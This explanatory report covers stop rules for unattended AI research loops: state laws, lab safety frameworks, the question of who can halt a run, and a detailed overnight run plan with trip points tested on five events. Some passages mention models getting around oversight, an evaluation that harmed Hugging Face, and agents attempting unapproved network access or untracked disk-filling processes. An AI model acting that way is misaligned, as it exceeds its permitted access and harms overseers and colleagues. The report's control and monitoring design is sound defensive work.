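Both state laws cover models that a company uses only internally, where most of its research loops run. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and send the state a summary of any internal risk assessment, normally every three months. A loop running five-minute experiments continuously would complete about 26,000 of them between summaries.

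These are duties to assess, and neither law specifies a result that must stop a run. But SB 53 requires a company to write and implement a framework and "comply with" it, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties if it doesn't. The state can therefore enforce a stop rule that a company puts in its framework, whereas a company that promises only to evaluate its models has to do only that. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep stop rules out. A company can also drop a rule later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

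The California bill's requirements for outside checks became weaker as it went through the legislature. A July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version that required annual third-party audits from 2030. The enacted law requires companies only to describe how they use third parties. New York may go further. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, a May 2026 bill, would have the state set minimum standards for these frameworks by July 2028.

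### Guidance from Singapore and NIST

The most practical government advice on agents is voluntary. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before deployment and to decide in advance which steps need human approval, particularly irreversible ones. It also covers testing and monitoring. An operator could turn most of this into a run plan.

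NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, before overnight research loops were common. It recommends that organisations have a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and that they assign responsibility for doing so. The advice is sound, but it doesn't define "inconsistently", and an operator would still have to supply all eight parts of the stop condition.

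### What the leading laboratories promise

Companies revise their safety frameworks often, so the dates of these promises matter.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High", which calls for stronger security, if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI is then supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

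This is a real stop rule, but that particular sign appears late. If progress has to stay fast for several months before anyone can confirm it, the loops responsible will have been running for all that time. (OpenAI's other sign, a superhuman research agent, could appear sooner.)

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has two thresholds. One is AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 pace. The other is AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. The main responses are tighter security for the model's weights and a review of the case that the model is safe. The review also covers large-scale internal use.

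Anthropic's 2025 policy set its first research threshold at AI that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. At that threshold, the policy required stronger security and a written case about the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to hold back unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, and put more weight on published risk reports and safety goals. It argued that pausing alone does little good if less careful competitors carry on. That may be true of the industry's overall pace, but it doesn't justify letting a faulty run continue overnight, since a hold of a few hours would set a company back very little against its competitors.

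All these thresholds are based on a model's capabilities. An agent well below them can still delete the only copy of a dataset or attack a real company by mistake, so a laboratory could follow its framework perfectly and still have no working way to stop a given run.

### Who has the power to stop

The three older practices place the power to stop in different hands.

| Practice | Who can stop the work | Nearest equivalent for AI |
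|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committee | The committee, by withholding approval | Measure 4.2 of the EU code, but the company approves its own work |
| Data monitoring committee | The sponsor, on the committee's advice | OpenAI's internal safety advisers and the EU code's outside evaluators |
| Interlock | The device, without asking anyone | The constraints in recital 73, which has no binding force |

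Current AI rules most closely resemble those for data monitoring committees. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Unlike members of a data monitoring committee, these advisers work for the company they advise.

The EU code's evaluators are more independent. They must not depend on the company financially or answer to its management, and the company must tell the AI Office whether and how their findings affected its decision to proceed. The CAIRO6 trial had a similar rule. But the code's evaluators test a model, usually around its release, and don't follow the results of a research run or have the power to pause one.

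Nothing in these rules resembles a biosafety committee, and the closest is a New York filing requirement. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer files a form and pays a fee, but nobody has to judge whether the work is safe. This requirement roughly corresponds to the NIH category in which an investigator notifies the committee and starts work.

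Congress has considered stronger rules. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a draft by Senate negotiators would let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, as would a House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the wording, a power to block releases might not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

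### Whether an outside body should control internal runs

One argument for an independent body is that a company that wants the result also decides whether the run is safe enough to continue, a conflict of interest that data monitoring committees exist to avoid. The harm can also fall on people who had no say in the run. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation and could not have stopped it. Internal runs also get less scrutiny than released products because they have no customers to notice problems. OpenAI's on-call staff could have paused the evaluation in June but decided not to.

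Opponents can point out that a leading laboratory may start thousands of runs in a day, too many for a committee that meets monthly to read. If the committee tried, it would probably end up approving them in bulk. Outside reviewers would also need access to unreleased models and research secrets, which creates a new way for both to leak. A mistaken order to stop could cost a large developer far more than the $320 at stake in the example run, and might give an advantage to a competitor in a country with no such body.

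Finding qualified people may be the biggest obstacle. The people who led the drafting of the EU code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They complained that urgent deadlines kept its experts so busy that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job". A body with power over research runs would compete for the same few people, and the companies it oversees can pay them more.

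Most of these objections apply to a body that reviews individual runs. A body could instead approve the limits for a class of tier 3 runs at the largest developers and require evidence from drills that the stops work. It would need the power to order a hold when a developer can't explain an incident. The hold could cover only the runs that share the suspected fault, so a mistaken hold would interrupt fewer runs.

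An outside regulator probably would not have predicted the message board at OpenAI, but it could have required a test connection from inside Anthropic's supposedly isolated environments. It could also have required the June alert at OpenAI to go to someone outside the team running the evaluation. It would still be too slow to act at 3 a.m., so every run would need its own automatic stop. For a tier 1 run, it would add paperwork and improve safety very little.

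## A complete specification for one night, tried on five events

The researcher in the example run is not legally required to write a run plan, but a complete one fits on a page. Some of its limits depend on the price of computing, and $40 an hour is high for a single GPU.

### Prices and run times in late 2026

*AI Cloud pricing*, from the cloud provider Nebius, listed Nvidia's widely rented H100 processor at $4.50 an hour in late November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported a lower market rate of $2.95. The plan keeps the $40 rate so that its limits match the earlier calculations. This table converts those limits for one H100 at Nebius's price.

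| | Example run | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly price | $40 | $4.50 |
| Eight-hour night | $320 | $36 |
| One five-minute experiment | $3.33 | $0.38 |
| Spending cap (ten hours) | $400 | $45 |
| Trip point for the billed cost, before measurement error | $350 | $39.38 |
| Half an hour on hold | $20 | $2.25 |

At the lower price, money is hardly a reason to avoid false stops. Money matters more when an agent can rent more machines. Modal, another cloud company, left an agent running for 15 hours, and it used 238 processor-hours, which would cost $1,071 at Nebius's H100 price.

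The plan should also record the date of each price. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that Nebius raised the H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October. A ten-hour cap written in September would have been $38.50, with a trip point of $33.69. If the billing page had no delay, a healthy run at the new price would reach the trip point and stop after about seven and a half hours.

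Ninety-six experiments a night is optimistic. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on rented machines, estimates about ten an hour on one processor, or 80 a night. Red Hat (2026) ran autoresearch unattended for 24 hours and completed 198, or 66 per eight hours. Starting a fresh machine for every experiment would reduce the total to about 56 a night at VESSL, a cloud service where each start takes three to four minutes. The plan therefore fixes times of day and treats 96 as a maximum.

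### The run plan

The names are invented. Novak is the researcher, Sato is Novak's deputy, Reid is the reviewer and Lund looks after the shared disk. The run has a rented machine to itself and shares only the disk, so the harness can switch the machine off without stopping anyone else's work.

| Part | Entry | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lower a small language model's test score from 1.000 bits per byte | Novak runs it |
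| Tier | 1 | Reid approved it on 4 December; approval ends on 3 January |
| Schedule | 7 December, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., in up to 96 five-minute slots | 71 slots for the agent's experiments, 5 for controls and, from 4:20 a.m., 20 for retraining |
| Machine | One, with one H100, at $40 an hour on 4 December | The provider's account allows no second machine |
| Allowed actions | Edit `train.py`; read the project folder and training text; run an experiment; request access in writing; stop | The harness refuses anything else |
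| Forbidden: network | The agent's programs have a connection beyond the machine | Block every attempt; hold if one succeeds or if the agent tries another program, account or password |
| Forbidden: data and scores | The agent's programs can read the test text or change the original data, or the log contains a score from an unapproved program | Hold |
| Forbidden: credentials | The agent's programs can read a working password or key | Do not start; hold if one turns up later |
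| Forbidden: cost, disk and time | Charges above $400; less than 50 GB free on the shared disk; a program still running at 6:15 a.m. | Act at the trip points below |
| Trip: billed cost | $342 | Power off |
| Trip: estimated cost | $390 | Power off |
| Trip: disk | 70 GB free, checked every 10 seconds | Kill the run's programs and hold |
| Trip: time | 6 a.m. | Save, end all programs and power off |
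| Trip: the agent's model use | $20, checked before each call | Save, end all programs and power off |
| Billing feed | No new figure for 90 minutes | Ask the provider for the machine's status; carry on if it answers within five minutes, otherwise let the run's permission expire |
| Stop: implausible gain | A score more than 0.02 below the best kept score, or more than 0.03 below the starting score | Hold |
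| Stop: missing score | A trained model without a valid score ten minutes after its experiment began | Hold |
| Stop: drift | A control more than 0.003 from the starting version's average | Hold |
| Stop: no progress | 30 of the agent's experiments in a row without improvement | Retrain early, then end the run |
| Stop: crashes | Three in a row | Run a control; hold if it fails |
| Stop: repeated crashes | Six in a row | Hold |
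| Phone call | The power-off command fails, or project data leave the machine | Novak at once and again after five minutes; Sato after ten |
| Silent message | Any hold | Novak and Reid, within one minute |
| Morning report | Refused requests, blocked connections, crashes and missing bills | Novak and Reid, at 9 a.m. |
| No answer | However long it lasts | The run stays on hold |
| Safe state | Files saved and machine off | 30 minutes after a hold begins |
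| Restart | A control within 0.003 of the average | Novak decides; Reid must agree after an implausible gain; Reid and the owner of anything affected decide after a forbidden state |
| Test before launch | 9:45 p.m.: a control, a test connection, a password search and a watchdog check; last full drill on 1 December | No start unless all four pass |

Published runs provide a rough check on the limits for results. Red Hat's agent lowered the score by 0.023 over its whole run, and SkyPilot's lowered it by 0.029 in eight hours with 16 processors. Limits of 0.02 for one edit and 0.03 for the night should therefore allow for a very good night on a single machine.

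The drift limit would catch a hardware swap. SkyPilot's agent noticed that identical settings scored about 0.005 better on the faster H200, because the model completed more training steps in five minutes. The plan doesn't stop the run for a bad score. Two ideas that Red Hat's agent tried scored badly, at 1.3 and 3.2, but the run still ended with a considerably better score than it started with.

These limits would be useless on a much slower computer. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) repeated an unchanged five-minute recipe on a Mac mini and measured a standard deviation of 0.038, which is 38 times the noise assumed for the example run. The Mac completed 20 training steps per experiment, while Red Hat's H100 completed 943. With that much noise, an edit with no real effect would look at least 0.02 better than the starting version's average about 30% of the time. Novak should first measure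 the noise on the actual machine, which would cost $33 for ten runs of the starting version.

### A score improves too much

The suspicious 1 a.m. edit scores 0.955, which is 0.025 below the best score and 0.045 below the starting score, so it breaks both limits on gains. The run goes on hold without waking anyone, and the machine has shut down by 1:32.

If the gain is genuine, the laboratory has lost the night's last 60 slots and the roughly $37 it spent on the half-hour hold and the morning's retraining. About $180 of the night's computing budget remains, so Novak can run most of the missing experiments the next evening. A genuine gain of this size should be rare, because it would exceed the total gain Red Hat's agent found in a day.

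### The billing feed goes silent

The last billing figure arrives at 12:10 a.m. At 1:40 the watchdog queries the provider for the machine's status, and the provider responds, so the run continues using a cost estimate based on elapsed time. The morning report lists the missing bills. The estimate leaves out storage, but at Nebius's price of 8 cents per GiB a month, even 1,000 GiB would add less than $1 overnight.

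The status request matters because the billing feed and the power-off command both depend on the provider. If an outage has disabled both, the watchdog cannot switch the machine off from outside. If no answer comes by 1:45, the watchdog stops renewing the run's permission, and the machine shuts itself down by 1:50. If the outage was brief and harmless, the laboratory has lost 50 slots. Some providers keep charging for a machine that has shut down from inside, so Novak should check the bill after the next drill.

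### The agent asks for network access

The agent's 3 a.m. request to download a larger language model goes into the morning report, and the run continues. If the request was harmless, one idea has to wait until the following night.

If the agent tries the download without asking, the blocked connection probably wastes one slot, worth $3.33. Download programs often try a second address when the first fails. Under the plan, this doesn't count as trying a new route, because otherwise the run could lose its remaining 36 slots over an ordinary retry.

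The set-up is a more likely source of false alarms. SkyPilot's published configuration installs software and downloads the training data whenever it prepares a new machine. Before the 9:45 test, Novak has to install the software, download the data (a cache of about 10 GB, by VESSL's figure) and then cut the network.

### Three experiments crash in a row

At 2 a.m. the agent's third experiment in a row crashes. The harness deletes any leftover files and trains the untouched starting version as a control. If the control scores normally, the machine is fine and the agent continues, after a false alarm that took five minutes and cost $3.33. If the control crashes too, the run goes on hold at about 2:05 and the machine switches off half an hour later.

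Ending the run after three failures in a row, as the harness in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* does, would be too strict for an agent that writes its own code. SkyPilot's agent submitted about 910 experiments and got about 700 valid results. The rest had crashed or were still queued. If they had all crashed, the crash rate would be 23%. At that rate, if crashes were independent, about half of all nights would have three in a row, and fewer than one in 100 would have six in a row. Real crashes also tend to cluster, because an agent may try several models that are all too large.

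### An unknown process writes to the shared disk

At 2:10 a.m. a process the harness doesn't recognise begins writing 3 GB a minute to the shared disk, which has 200 GB free. No rule covers unknown processes, so the harness does nothing until 2:53, when free space reaches the 70 GB trip point. It then kills the run's programs, puts the run on hold and sends a silent message to Novak and Reid.

This is a bad result whoever owns the process. If it belongs to a colleague's machine, the harness has stopped a run that wasn't at fault and lost 37 slots, while the process keeps writing to the disk. Other researchers' programs start to fail at 3:00, and the disk is full by 3:17. Lund could have stopped the process but gets no alert.

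If the agent started the process under an account that the harness doesn't track, killing the run's known programs won't stop it. Switching off the machine will, but only at 3:23, six minutes after the disk has filled.

### The amendment

Lowering or raising the 70 GB trip point would not help, because the harness would still be guessing whose process it was. It can find out by experiment. The amended plan adds a rule for when free space, judged by the average over the last ten minutes, is on course to fall below 50 GB within an hour:

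1. The harness blocks all writing from the run's machine to the shared disk for one minute.
2. If free space stops falling, the run's machine is the likely source. The block stays in place and the run goes on hold.
3. If free space keeps falling, the source is elsewhere. The harness lifts the block, lets the agent continue and sends Lund a silent message.
4. If the disk is still on course to cross the limit ten minutes later, the harness phones Lund, and then Lund's deputy, Berg. It phones at once if less than 20 minutes remain.

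In the example, the rule acts at about 2:17. If the run is filling the disk, the writing stops with 179 GB still free. If a colleague's process is filling it, Lund's phone rings at 2:28, about half an hour before the disk reaches the limit. A process writing much faster could fill the disk before anyone answered.

The cost depends on how often colleagues write large files at night. With 200 GB free, anyone who writes more than about 21 GB in ten minutes will trigger the rule. Suppose this happens on ten out of 50 nights, always for a harmless reason. Each time, the one-minute block spoils the experiment in progress, so the laboratory loses ten experiments, worth $33.

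The amendment will also cause an occasional false hold, because if a colleague's copy happens to finish during the blocked minute, the harness will wrongly identify the run as the cause. If that happens one time in ten, the amendment adds one false hold every 50 nights, which wastes half a night on average. The total loss is about 58 slots out of 4,800, or 1.2%. If two of the ten copies last long enough to trigger a call, Lund also wakes up twice for nothing.

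Pausing the run every time would be simpler but would waste about 480 slots, or 10%. Novak can replace these invented rates with real ones by replaying the rule on the disk's records. Reid has to approve the amended plan before the next run.

### If the run uses up samples

If an instrument destroys what it measures, the run needs a budget for material as well as money. In PACE-SIMS, the mass spectrometry run at Oak Ridge, the agent rejected five of 35 measurements and repeated them on spare spots. Ievlev and colleagues had also reserved spots for tuning the instrument.

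If each measurement independently has a one-in-seven chance of failing, a plan for 30 good measurements needs nine spares to have a 95% chance of finishing. Five spares would be enough only 62% of the time. Three of the five failures had a common cause, so a cautious researcher would reserve more than nine.

| Entry | Overnight computing | Instrument that uses up samples |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | 1 | 2 for approved methods on harmless materials, so the instrument's owner must also approve |
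| Slots in eight hours | Up to 96 | 28 to 43, at 11 to 17 minutes each |
| Budget | $400 | A spending cap, 30 planned spots and at least nine spares |
| Extra trip point | None | Hold when two spares remain |
| Failures | Run a control after three crashes | Repeat once on a spare, then hold |
| Confirming a result | 20 retraining slots | Three repeats of each measurement, on spots reserved in advance |
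| Implausible result | Retrain the edit five times | Reanalyse the raw data first, and use a spare only if doubt remains |
| Safe state | Machine off | Beam blocked, with vacuum and temperature steady |
| Phone call | Harm continues during the hold | The same, or the sample will deteriorate before morning |
| Test before launch | Control run and test connection | Planted faults on a simulated instrument, then one measurement on a tuning spot |

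The trip point is two spares because the failing ion source in PACE-SIMS used up two. The system keeps each complete raw measurement, so reanalysing old data can sometimes answer a new question without a new spot. The published code also includes a simulated instrument, so a laboratory can rehearse faults without using any material.

The starting time should change as well. All the hands-on work in the PACE-SIMS session fell within the first hour and a half. One session is weak evidence, but it suggests starting at about 4 p.m., while an operator is still in the building, and letting the run continue into the evening.
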